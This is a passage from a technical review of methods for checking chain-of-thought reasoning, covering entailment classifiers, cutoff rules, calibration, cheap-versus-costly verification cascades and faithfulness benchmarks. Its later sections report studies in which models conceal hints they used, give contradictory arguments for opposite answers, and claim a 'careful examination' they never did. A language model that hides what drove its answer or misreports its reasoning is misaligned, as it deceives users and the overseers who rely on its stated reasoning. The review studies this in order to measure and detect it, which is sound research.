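Other results suggest that structure does carry information. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B label the links between steps, then trained a graph network on the links and position data, without any text. Their system, CoT2Graph, correctly predicted 70.5% of outcomes for one model's GPQA traces, compared with 68.2% for LCoT2Tree and 65.9% for length alone.

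Adding text features to CoT2Graph lowered its accuracy to 64.8%, whereas LCoT-GV depends on them. One possible reason is that Banfi's team had 545 traces, probably one per question, so the network couldn't gain anything by recognising a question. Another is that 545 traces are too few to learn from text.

Jaulmes and Alam didn't run the most important ablation, which would remove the entailment links or give the step vectors to a classifier without a graph. The network might do almost as well from the text alone, so we can't tell how much DeBERTa contributes.

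### Why MATH is harder

Jaulmes and Alam attribute the weak result on MATH to language models' difficulty with mathematical inference. They cite *Math Natural Language Inference* by de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025), who took 31 sentences from category theory abstracts. For each sentence, three team members each wrote an entailment, a contradiction and a neutral statement, producing 279 pairs. Ten language models labelled between 71% and 91% of the pairs correctly.

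The models had most trouble with neutral pairs, often because they ignored a condition. In one pair, the premise is that an object is known to have a property "in the nilpotent case", and the hypothesis is that the object is not known to have it. The pair is neutral because the object may lack the property in other cases, but models labelled it a contradiction. A similar mistake could create false contradiction links in a maths trace that works through several cases.

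Still, this study only partly explains the MATH result. De Paiva and colleagues tested prompted language models instead of DeBERTa and chose sentences with few or no formulas, whereas MATH traces are full of algebra.

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) is older but closer to the problem. It turned arithmetic word problems into NLI pairs. In one, Gary has 73 dollars and spends 55 on a pet snake, and the hypothesis states how much is left. BERT, trained on MNLI, labelled 42.2% of the pairs correctly, and an early GPT model trained the same way got 50.0%, the score expected from guessing. On a set of news sentences, the GPT model's accuracy fell from 72% to 51% when the researchers changed a number in the hypothesis, such as 79 deaths to 80. These models predate DeBERTa, but *DKE-Research at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) still describes DeBERTa classifiers as vulnerable to changed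 numbers.

DeBERTa is therefore probably unreliable on algebra, but the step vectors could be at fault too, since MiniLM may also represent formulas poorly. Comparing DeBERTa's links in MATH traces with links drawn by people would help to separate these two explanations.

### What the test measures

The labels depend only on the final answer, although Jaulmes and Alam describe their task as verifying reasoning. Programs assigned them by comparing the chosen option or mathematical result with the official one, or by running the code. A trace full of invalid steps therefore counts as correct if its answer is right, and one slip at the end is enough to make a trace count as incorrect.

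This matters a great deal in long traces. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models don't use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer. Jiang and colleagues found traces that reached the right answer by guessing, trying every possibility or making a very late correction.

A network can also be useful for predicting answers but find few of the faulty steps. Banfi and colleagues trained a second network on the same kind of graph to find steps with errors, using labels from GPT-5 Mini. It recognised only 7.9% of the faulty steps and 7.0% of the partly faulty ones. LCoT-GV also has the text, so it might do better, but the paper doesn't test it on single steps. The paper describes DeltaBench as too small for training, but its human labels could still have been used as a test.

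### Computing cost

The main practical argument for LCoT-GV is that it builds its graphs without calling a large language model. For a trace of 400 thoughts, LCoT2Tree calls DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, 399 times to compare neighbouring thoughts. It makes further calls for the sketch and to match thoughts to its steps. Jiang and colleagues themselves say the process takes a lot of computation.

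Jaulmes and Alam report that building a graph takes up to three minutes on one V100, an older graphics processor, and that training the graph network takes less than half an hour. They don't give a running time for LCoT2Tree, so the saving is likely but unmeasured. Checking a trace can take longer than generating it. Generating the 8,000 traces took 16 hours on two H100s, which are much faster than a V100, or about 14 seconds of processor time per trace.

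A smaller language model may be just as practical as DeBERTa. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, Llama 3.1 8B took an average of 2.28 minutes per trace to label the links in CoT2Graph's GPQA traces. Those traces averaged 62 steps, and longer ones would take more time because CoT2Graph compares every pair of steps.

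## Turning a probability into a verdict

An entailment classifier outputs three probabilities, so a checker needs a rule that turns them into pass or fail. The choice of rule can reverse the verdict on a step. A cutoff that works on one kind of text may fail on another, and if most steps are valid, even a fairly accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Some recent systems therefore use a check that needs little compute to decide only the clear cases, and send the rest to one that needs more.

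### One step under several rules

Suppose the classifier gives a step 0.45 for entailment, 0.50 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | Neutral is highest | Fail |
| Entailment of at least 0.5 | 0.45 is too low | Fail |
| Link to an earlier step above 0.7 | 0.45 and 0.05 are both too low | No link |
| Cutoff tuned on labelled steps | Depends on the cutoff | Pass at 0.40, fail at 0.60 |
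| Entailment against contradiction, without neutral | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90 | Pass |
| Ranking by entailment minus contradiction | 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 | No verdict, but beats a rival with 0.30 |

Sanyal and colleagues used the first rule for RoBERTa and the second for prompted models such as Flan-T5, whose score compares only "Yes" with "No". The two rules are the same when there are only two possible answers.

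Sanyal's team also merged neutral and contradiction into "not support". Merging the labels after picking the most probable one doesn't change which steps pass, but adding the two probabilities first is stricter, because entailment then needs a probability above 0.5. Merging also hides whether a failed step conflicts with its premises or merely lacks one, a distinction that would be useful for repairing the chain. Sanyal and colleagues point out that merging is only legitimate for datasets in which neutral means that there isn't enough evidence.

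Leaving neutral out has the opposite effect. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) leaves it out when checking scientific claims with DeBERTa. Each claim is compared with five sentences from a source, and ignoring neutral keeps four irrelevant sentences from outweighing one that supports the claim. But if all five are irrelevant, the totals might be 0.04 for entailment and 0.02 for contradiction. Entailment then makes up 0.67 of the sum, so the claim counts as supported even though the classifier gave entailment almost no probability.

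The cutoff of 0.7 comes from LCoT-GV, which uses it to decide which steps to link, not which steps pass. Jaulmes and Alam don't report trying other values. A strict cutoff is reasonable for linking, since the program compares each new step with dozens of candidates and any comparison could produce a false link.

You et al. tuned the cutoff for ARES by trying every score that occurred in the tuning data and keeping the one with the highest macro-F1. To avoid testing on the same examples, they split each dataset into five parts, tuned on one and tested on the other four, and repeated this for each part. This is a fair procedure, but the tuning and test steps still come from the same dataset. A user with a new kind of text would first have to label some steps. Macro-F1 may also be the wrong target, because it doesn't account for how much worse it might be to miss an error than to flag a good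 step.

### Ranking explanations with IBE-Eval

Ranking avoids the cutoff, but it always picks a winner, even if every candidate is bad. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) applied ranking to questions about causes and effects. In one question, a balloon expanded, and the possible causes are "I blew into it" and "I pricked it". A language model explains each option in a series of if-then steps, and their system, IBE-Eval, chooses the option with the better explanation.

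One part of the score comes from a RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI. It takes the "if" part of a step as the premise and the "then" part as the hypothesis:

step score = P(entailment) − P(contradiction)

The explanation's score is the average of its steps' scores. A step with 0.96 for neutral and 0.02 for each of the other labels scores 0, but so does one with 0.48 for entailment and 0.48 for contradiction. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a step classified as unsupported from one where most of the probability is split evenly between entailment and contradiction.

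IBE-Eval combines this score with four others. They measure whether a logic program can derive the conclusion, how many rules the proof needs, how many new concepts the explanation introduces, and how much it hedges with words such as "might". A linear regression sets the weights. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, where guessing would get 50%:

| Questions and model | NLI score alone | First three other scores | With NLI score added | All five |
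|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, GPT-3.5 | 66 | 70 | 73 | 77 |
| COPA, Llama 2 13B | 66 | 65 | 71 | 74 |
| COPA, Llama 2 7B | 56 | 65 | 69 | 70 |
| E-CARE, GPT-3.5 | 56 | 72 | 73 | 74 |
| E-CARE, Llama 2 13B | 57 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| E-CARE, Llama 2 7B | 59 | 65 | 69 | 73 |

The NLI score adds one to six points, about three on average. Each test has 500 questions, so a one-point gain is only five questions. Dalal's team added the hedging score last and didn't test the full system without the NLI score, so the NLI score could contribute less there.

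The full system beats GPT-3.5 as a judge, but GPT-3.5 scored only 43% to 63%. People shown the same kind of explanations picked the right one at least 90% of the time.

The NLI score here probably measures plausibility. The language model generates a background assumption for each step, but the classifier doesn't receive it, so the score depends on whether the classifier has learned that pricked balloons deflate. Plausibility helps in choosing a likely cause. The logic program, which tests whether the conclusion can be derived, scored only 51% to 55% on its own, because the models generated equally consistent explanations for wrong answers. Dalal and colleagues also warn that the average can hide a weak step, especially in a long explanation.

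### When 0.9 means 90%

A fixed cutoff such as 0.5 or 0.7 is easiest to justify if the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among all the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.7, 70% are right. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by probability, often ten of them, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average probability:

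error = Σ (share of predictions in bin k) × |accuracy in bin k − average probability in bin k|

Suppose 80 of 100 predictions have an average probability of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while the other 20 average 0.65 and 50% of them are right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all the logits by one number, T, before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. In the first copper example, the logits were 3.2, 0.4 and −1.5, which gave entailment a probability of 0.93. With T = 2, they become 1.6, 0.2 and −0.75, and the probability falls to 0.75, so the step would no longer pass a cutoff of 0.8.

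Temperature scaling never changes the most probable label, so it makes no difference to a checker that uses only the label. It also makes little difference if the user retunes the cutoff afterwards. It matters more in ARES, which uses the probability itself to decide how often a step stays among the premises. The ARES paper suggests temperature scaling for poorly calibrated entailment models.

The clearest measurements for NLI are from 2020. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, then tested them on SNLI and on the more varied MNLI:

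| Classifier and test pairs | Accuracy | Calibration error | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 90.0% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.2% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| BERT, MNLI | 73.5% | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 78.8% | 3.6 | 1.5 |

These errors are small, and the best values of T were only 1.16 to 1.41. But the scaled MNLI results may not show how large the errors are on unfamiliar text. Desai and Durrett write that they chose T using data similar to the classifier's training data, yet they list a separate T for MNLI, which suggests that they used labelled MNLI pairs to choose it.

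MNLI is also fairly close to SNLI, since crowdworkers wrote both under similar instructions. On HellaSWAG, a set of commonsense questions chosen to mislead language models, the error was about 12 points for both networks, and scaling barely changed it. A line of algebra or an invented-word puzzle is arguably at least as far from SNLI as HellaSWAG is from the data used to train the networks tested on it.

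There seems to be no comparable test on reasoning steps with human labels, where calibration is probably worse than on MNLI.

### Why a cutoff fails on different text

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues chose their cutoff of 0.52 on claims from SciFact, where DeBERTa's macro-F1 for the two labels present was 0.72. In the main test, which has all three labels, its macro-F1 was only 0.32. More than three quarters of the claims in that test came from a second dataset, CliniFact, which covers clinical research.

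Most of the drop could come from the rule itself rather than from DeBERTa handling clinical language badly. The system answers "not enough evidence" only if both ratios are below 0.52, and because they add up to 1, both must then be between 0.48 and 0.52. It should almost never give that answer, although it is the right one for 1,025 of the 2,035 claims, all of them from CliniFact. Its F1 on that label would then be close to zero. It would also wrongly label those claims as supported or contradicted, which would lower the other two F1 scores.

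The team couldn't have found this problem using its tuning claims. All 166 were either supported or contradicted, and the team counted every "not enough evidence" verdict as a mistake, which favours a low cutoff. The same thing could happen with reasoning chains if someone tunes a checker only on valid and negated steps, because those steps don't show how it treats unsupported ones.

A cutoff can also fail because errors are more or less common in the new text than in the text used to set it. *HalluScan* (2026) tuned cutoffs for six hallucination detection methods in one domain and tried them in others. In the scientific domain, 186 of 200 answers contained a hallucination, compared with 5 of 200 in the commonsense domain. Cutoffs tuned in the domains with many hallucinations got an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in similar domains, but only 0.06 in the commonsense domain.

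Part of that collapse comes from how F1 is calculated. A checker that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.96 if 93% of the answers are wrong and 0.05 if 2.5% are. A cutoff tuned on data where nearly every answer is wrong will tend to flag nearly every answer, so its F1 will be high on that data and low where errors are rare.

The remedy is to label some steps from the new text, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If one step in eight is wrong, 200 labelled steps contain about 25 errors. A checker that catches 70% of those 25 could easily have a true detection rate anywhere from 50% to 90%.

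### How many alarms are false

The share of wrong steps also affects how often a flagged step is actually wrong. Suppose that 100 of 800 steps (12.5%) are wrong, and that a checker flags 70% of the wrong steps and 20% of the correct ones. It then flags 70 wrong steps and 140 correct ones, so only one in three flagged steps is wrong.

In general, if a share π of steps is wrong, the checker catches a share r of them, and it falsely flags a share f of the good steps, then:

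share of alarms that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If half of all steps were wrong, 78% of the same checker's alarms would be right. When only 12.5% are wrong, the checker would have to cut its false alarms from 20% to 10% of good steps for half of its alarms to be right. A pass is more informative, since only 30 of the 590 steps that pass are wrong, or about 5%, compared with 12.5% before the check.

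False alarms are a bigger problem for whole chains than for single steps. If a checker falsely flags 5% of good steps, independently of each other, about 64% of sound 20-step chains will get at least one false alarm. To reduce that to 10%, the checker could falsely flag only about one good step in 190.

An alarm on any step is only weak evidence that the chain is flawed. Suppose half of all 20-step chains contain one bad step, and the checker catches it 70% of the time. The checker raises at least one alarm on 89% of flawed chains, counting false alarms, and on 64% of sound chains. An alarm therefore raises the probability that the chain is flawed from 50% to only 58%.

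Real false alarms are probably not independent. A classifier that can't handle algebra will flag many steps in the same chain, so more of the other sound chains will have no false alarms. But a 5% false-alarm rate is optimistic. In Sadeddine and Suchanek's tests, DeBERTa rejected about 13% of valid steps even in school science, its best subject.

### A cheap check before a costly one

A checker can pass some cases to a stronger check instead of deciding them itself. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a "weak" check scores each response, and the system then accepts it, rejects it or sends it to a "strong" check. The weak check uses fewer resources than the strong one. They prove that if the weak check's score is calibrated, the best policy needs only two cutoffs. It rejects responses that score below the lower cutoff, accepts those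 above the upper one and sends the rest to the strong check.

A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Let w be the probability that a step is valid. Suppose the costly check costs 1, accepting a bad step costs 10, and rejecting a good one costs 4. The expected costs are:

- accept: 10 × (1 − w)
- reject: 4 × w
- costly check: 1

Accepting has the lowest expected loss if w is above 0.9, and rejecting has the lowest if w is below 0.25. The step with 0.45 for entailment has an expected loss of 5.5 if accepted and 1.8 if rejected, so it goes to the further check. Without that option, the best single cutoff would be 10 / (10 + 4), or about 0.71. A cutoff of 0.5 is right only if both mistakes are equally bad.

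Scores must be *sharp*, meaning often close to 0 or 1, as well as calibrated. If 87.5% of steps are valid, a checker that gives every step 0.875 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish valid steps from invalid ones. Entailment classifiers may instead give sharp scores that are poorly calibrated, in which case their confident mistakes would never reach the more intensive check.

Because calibration is hard to guarantee, Kiyani and colleagues also built an algorithm that adjusts both cutoffs during use. The user sets a limit α on the share of bad responses the system may accept without the costly check, and a similar limit for rejecting good ones. The system sends a small random share of the clear cases to the costly check as well, since it would otherwise never learn about its confident mistakes. Whenever the costly check finds a bad response, the upper cutoff moves:

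new cutoff = old cutoff + η × (m − α) / q

Here m is 1 if the response scored above the cutoff and 0 if it didn't, q is the probability with which the system sent it to the costly check, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 0.05 and η is 0.01. If a bad response scored above the cutoff and was randomly sent to the costly check with probability 0.1, the cutoff rises by 0.095. If the bad response was in the uncertain range, where every case gets the costly check, the cutoff falls by 0.0005.

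The theorem about this algorithm needs no assumptions about the low-compute check, but its guarantee is loose. With η = 0.05, random checks on 10% of the clear cases and 90% confidence, the bound on the error rate is 32 percentage points above the target after 1,000 bad responses, and still about 3 points above it after 100,000. In the experiments, the actual error rates ended within a percentage point of a 5% target.

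Those experiments used competition maths problems and small Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, and DeepSeek-Chat gave the cheap scores. These are the results for Sudoku, where the costly check examines single moves:

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Costly check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two cutoffs, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two cutoffs, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
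| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

The second policy runs 46% fewer compute-heavy checks and solves almost as many puzzles. On the hardest maths problems, the scores that take little compute were worse at separating right from wrong solutions. Accuracy on those problems was 60% with two compute-heavy checks per problem and 63.5% with 2.8.

These savings may not carry over to entailment classifiers. The less resource-intensive check was a prompted language model, and the more intensive one compared each response with the known solution, which isn't available in ordinary use. If an LLM judge replaced that comparison, the judge's mistakes would remain.

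*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses an NLI classifier followed by a language model to check claims by AI agents that search for information and write reports. The combined system was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER but only 87.3% on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. Because these figures are for the combined system, they don't show how many of the mistakes were confident classifier verdicts that were never passed to the language model.

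Requiring both models to agree is less promising. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues accepted a verdict of "support" or "contradict" only if DeBERTa and a language model both gave it, and otherwise defaulted to "not enough evidence". Macro-F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.74 for Qwen3 8B, from 0.72 to 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.64 to 0.60 for Mistral 7B. DeBERTa on its own scored far below all three, and its disagreements often overturned correct verdicts. A system with two cutoffs limits these errors by using the weaker model's verdict only when that model is confident.

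Passing only uncertain claims to a stronger model can still let more errors through than having the stronger model check every claim. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared a commercial model that gives decisions instead of text with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. The commercial model cost 187 times less, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. But when the commercial model passed the claims it was unsure of to GPT-6 Astra, the pair accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra alone. The sample was too small to show whether choosing which claims to pass on by confidence works better than choosing them at random.

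## FaithCoT-Bench: whether a valid chain is the one the model used

A better threshold can make a classifier more accurate about whether steps are valid, but a valid chain may not be the one that produced the answer. As the copper example showed, an entailment score alone can't establish which chain the model used, but it could help if invalid steps were more common in unfaithful chains. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested this with RoBERTa in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* and found no detectable link after controlling for chain length.

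### Why the text can't settle the question

The argument has three premises:

1. An entailment classifier sees only text, so it always gives the same chain the same score.
2. Different internal processes can lead a model to write the same chain, and the chain may describe only some of them correctly.
3. A score that is the same whichever process took place can't show which one did.

It follows that the score alone can't establish that a chain is faithful.

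Experiments with hints provide some evidence for the second premise. Angdembay and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B an algebra problem, which it got wrong. When the prompt included a hint suggesting the right answer, the model wrote a coherent derivation of it and never mentioned the hint. It might well have written a similar derivation without help. On problems where a hint had corrected Llama's answer in this way, a second attempt without the hint succeeded 59% of the time.

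The argument applies equally to LLM judges, logic solvers and people, if all they have is the chain. Validity and faithfulness can occur in any combination:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The model works out that copper conducts electricity because it is a metal and all metals do, and writes that down. | The model copies the answer from a note in the prompt, then writes the same argument about metals. |
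| Invalid | The model decides that salt water is a metal because metals conduct electricity and so does salt water, and writes exactly that. | The model remembers the answer to a maths problem, then presents a test of one case as a proof. |

### Coherent arguments for contradictory answers

Models also write plausible but unfaithful chains when the prompt contains no hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres in one chain, but argued in the other that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

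The team sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general tendency to answer yes or no to that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts but not its line of argument, for example by giving the same film two different release dates. Each answer may then follow from the dates stated, so an entailment check could pass both chains. These cases aren't certain to be unfaithful, since the wording of a question might affect which date the model recalls. That can't explain the 18% of pairs in which the model kept the same facts and changed its argument. (Both shares are medians over eight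 models.)

### Illogical jumps to right answers

The best reply to the argument is that some invalid steps are hard to explain if the chain is faithful. If a model gets the right answer to a hard problem but its chain relies on a step that couldn't have led to that answer, something the chain leaves out probably produced it.

This reply is compatible with the three premises because it treats an invalid step as evidence of unfaithfulness, not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often faithful chains also contain invalid steps.

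Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such jumps in solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. They chose problems whose answers are difficult to guess and kept only solutions with correct answers, to avoid counting ordinary mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each important step, such as whether it made an obviously invalid deduction, whether the answer depended on it, and whether the model that wrote the solution later acknowledged the error. One of the researchers reviewed every solution that Claude flagged.

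| Model | Right answers | With an illogical shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 114 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 172 | 2 |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 115 | 1 |

The rate is therefore 19% for Claude without thinking and 4% with it. The published rates for the Qwen models are 8.7% and 2.4%, but each seems to have been calculated with the other model's number of right answers. With the numbers in the table, the rates would be about 24% and 1%.

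One problem from the 2024 exam asks for which n there are positive integers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude tested a single example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n above 1, and gave the right answer, n = 1. An entailment classifier should reject the claim that every n above 1 was ruled out, since one failed example doesn't rule out the others. But it should also reject an earlier step, which gives c as 2 although its arithmetic uses 3. That error is probably a slip, and an entailment score can't distinguish it from the unsupported claim.

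When Claude judged its own steps in a separate conversation, it flagged 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcut steps, compared with 7% of the others. This is the best evidence that the shortcuts aren't just mistakes and that something unstated produced the answers. However, the other steps are far more numerous, so only 17 of the 105 steps it flagged were confirmed shortcuts. Even among right answers, a step that looks illogical is usually not an unfaithful shortcut by this study's standard.

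Another result counts against the reply. The team had Claude re-solve, twice each, the 13 problems on which it had used shortcuts. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut, and only five of those had the right answer, compared with eight of the nine without a shortcut. If a reliable hidden process had supplied the answers, the solutions with shortcuts should have been right more often. Many of their answers were probably guesses, and the original test kept only the guesses that happened to be correct.

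Memorised answers don't seem to be the main explanation either, because shortcuts also appeared in solutions to the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended. For the problem above, Claude may have tried a few cases and guessed. If so, the chain is a fairly accurate account of how Claude found the answer, and the main misleading part is the mention of a careful examination.

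### How people labelled chains in FaithCoT-Bench

Researchers need chains with known labels to measure how well a detector works. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 chains that four language models had written for questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Two experts on language model reasoning independently labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, then discussed their disagreements and dropped any chain they couldn't agree on.

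The annotators couldn't observe how the models had reached their answers, so they looked for signs in the text. Some signs suggest that the model chose its answer first, such as explaining only the option it chose. Others are breaks in the reasoning, such as reversing a conclusion without explanation. Breaks were the main reason for 58% of the unfaithful labels, and the most common sign overall was a skipped step. An entailment classifier should notice skipped steps, so these labels partly measure validity. That should help a classifier tested against them.

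Agreement between the annotators was high after their discussions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject. Kappa is read like Krippendorff's alpha, the measure used for REVEAL. But high agreement only shows that the annotators read the text the same way. One question asks what the word "coma" originally stood for. The chain states that it comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes that it didn't stand for any phrase. The annotators labelled this unfaithful because the model had supposedly overturned its earlier reasoning, but a Greek origin is a good reason to think that the word isn't an abbreviation.

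The guidelines allow a chain with factual or logical errors to count as faithful if it shows how the model really reasoned. In the original counts, 189 of the 393 chains with wrong answers were faithful, and 185 of the 790 with right answers were unfaithful.

### Which detectors Shen's team tested

The original benchmark tested eleven detectors, counting two simple baselines, and none used an entailment classifier. The table averages the published F1 scores of those that ran on all four models:

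| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| LLM judge, asked whether the chain is faithful | 62 |
| LLM judge, asked whether each step is sound | 55 |
| Add a mistake to the chain and see if the answer changes | 45 |
| Stop the chain early | 41 |
| Paraphrase steps | 40 |
| Remove steps | 36 |
| Shuffle the answer options | 34 |
| Random guessing | 32 |

The other three detectors use the probabilities that a model gives to its own words, so they ran only on the two models with open weights. The best averaged 47, compared with 40 for random guessing.

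The judge that checks single steps is the closest to an entailment check. It scored lower than the judge that checks whole chains in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, and Shen and colleagues conclude that reasoning errors don't necessarily imply unfaithfulness. That conclusion already follows from their definition. The gap between the judges is weaker evidence for it, because the faithfulness judge prompt they print uses nearly the same definitions as the annotators' guidelines, which may account for part of the whole-chain judge's lead.

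### RoBERTa's scores against the human labels

Angdembay and colleagues ran the missing test of whether chains with more unsupported steps were more likely to be labeled unfaithful. They checked each step with a RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI, using the question and all earlier steps as the premise.

FaithCoT-Bench uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful chain gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC equals (D + 1)/2, where D is Somers' D.

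The simplest signal tested is whether the final answer is wrong. In the version of the benchmark used here, 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains (69%) have wrong answers, and 682 of the 963 faithful ones (71%) have right answers. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is the average of these two shares, or about 0.70. In practice this signal isn't available, because it requires the answer key.

The next table gives AUROC on the 633 chains for which every signal was available:

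| Signal | All chains | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsupported steps, by RoBERTa | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Effect of removing steps, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

RoBERTa's count of unsupported steps did no better than a count of all the steps. Its average entailment score did worse, at 0.493. On the full set of 1,303 chains, dividing the number of unsupported steps by the chain's length gave an AUROC of 0.528 for chains with right answers and 0.507 for chains with wrong ones, neither distinguishable from guessing.

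Validity and faithfulness could still be related despite this result. The number of unsupported steps rose almost in line with the number of steps, so RoBERTa probably rejected a similar share of steps in most chains, whatever their quality. MNLI also contains almost no algebra. In Shen's tests, the judge that looked for bad steps scored well above random guessing, which suggests that a better validity checker would show some link with these labels.

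On wrong answers, only the LLM judge beat guessing. The other signals may still have small effects, since RoBERTa's true AUROC there could be as high as about 0.61 within the margin of error. On the full set, the judge scored 0.782 overall, 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. The judge reads only the question and the chain, and the annotators saw no more than that, so its scores show that it agrees with human readers but don't establish that it can detect the process behind an answer.

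The 69% figure is uncertain. In the counts Shen's team originally published, only 204 of 389 unfaithful chains (52%) had wrong answers, and the labels have changed considerably since. Angdembay and colleagues also think it plausible that the annotators knew which answers were right, which could have made them more suspicious of chains with wrong answers.

### Removing steps from the text

Besides reading the chain, researchers can change something and observe how the model responds. One signal in the table is computed by removing each step from the text and measuring how much the probability of the model's answer changes. The answer should depend on the steps in a faithful chain, so a large change should indicate faithfulness.

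Used as intended, the measure does worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.349, because answers depended more on the steps in chains that people had labelled unfaithful than in those labelled faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a made-up justification fails without it. That is plausible, but the annotators never observed the model's reasoning process, so the disagreement could also mean that some of their labels are wrong.

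The team found the same reversal in chains whose labels don't depend on human readers. The unfaithful chains came from problems that a model got wrong on its own but right with a hint it never mentioned. AUROC was 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5 7B. As the team acknowledges, this result is less independent than it seems. The faithful chains came from problems that the model had solved without a hint, which it could be expected to solve even with a step missing. The team reports no RoBERTa scores for the hinted chains, although those chains would test an entailment classifier more fairly than the human labels do.

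### Removing knowledge from the model

Deleting a sentence from a chain doesn't remove what the model knows, so Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They briefly trained the model to make the content of one step less likely, then asked for the answer again, this time without a chain. If the answer changed, they inferred that the model had relied on that information.

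The method works only if the training removes the targeted step and little else. The probability of that step fell by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset. On unrelated questions from the same dataset, the models gave the same answer as before at least 94% of the time, and their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases across four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Tutek and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound on faithfulness. An unchanged answer may mean that the chain was unfaithful, that the unlearning failed, or that the model had another route to the same answer.

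The test is lenient in counting a chain as faithful if a single step matters, even if none of the others do. It measures whether the chain matches knowledge the model uses when answering directly, but doesn't show whether the model used the written steps when it had them.

Even so, one result bears directly on entailment. The team found a correlation of only 0.15 between people's ratings of how well individual steps support the answer and the effect of unlearning each step. The correlation rose to 0.27 when they left out steps whose removal made the model more confident in its answer. Imperfect unlearning must explain some of this weakness. But if people's judgments of support are such a poor guide to which steps a model depends on, a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would be a poor guide too.

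### Comparing stated support with measured dependence

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, combine the two kinds of evidence. They first identify each step's support, a minimal set of earlier steps that, together with the question, make the step "locally derivable". Local derivability is close to entailment in ordinary text, but they find the support by prompting a large language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rather than by using an entailment classifier. Two other language models chose largely the same supporting steps.

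They then measure what the model's predictions depend on. D₂ is how much the predicted words change when the model sees the supporting steps instead of the question alone. D₁ is how much they change again when it also sees all the other earlier steps. The score is:

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

If the supporting steps account for a change of 3.8 and the rest of the chain adds 0.2, unfaithfulness is 0.2/4, or 5%. A chain of entirely valid steps can still score badly if the model relies heavily on earlier text that its stated argument doesn't use.

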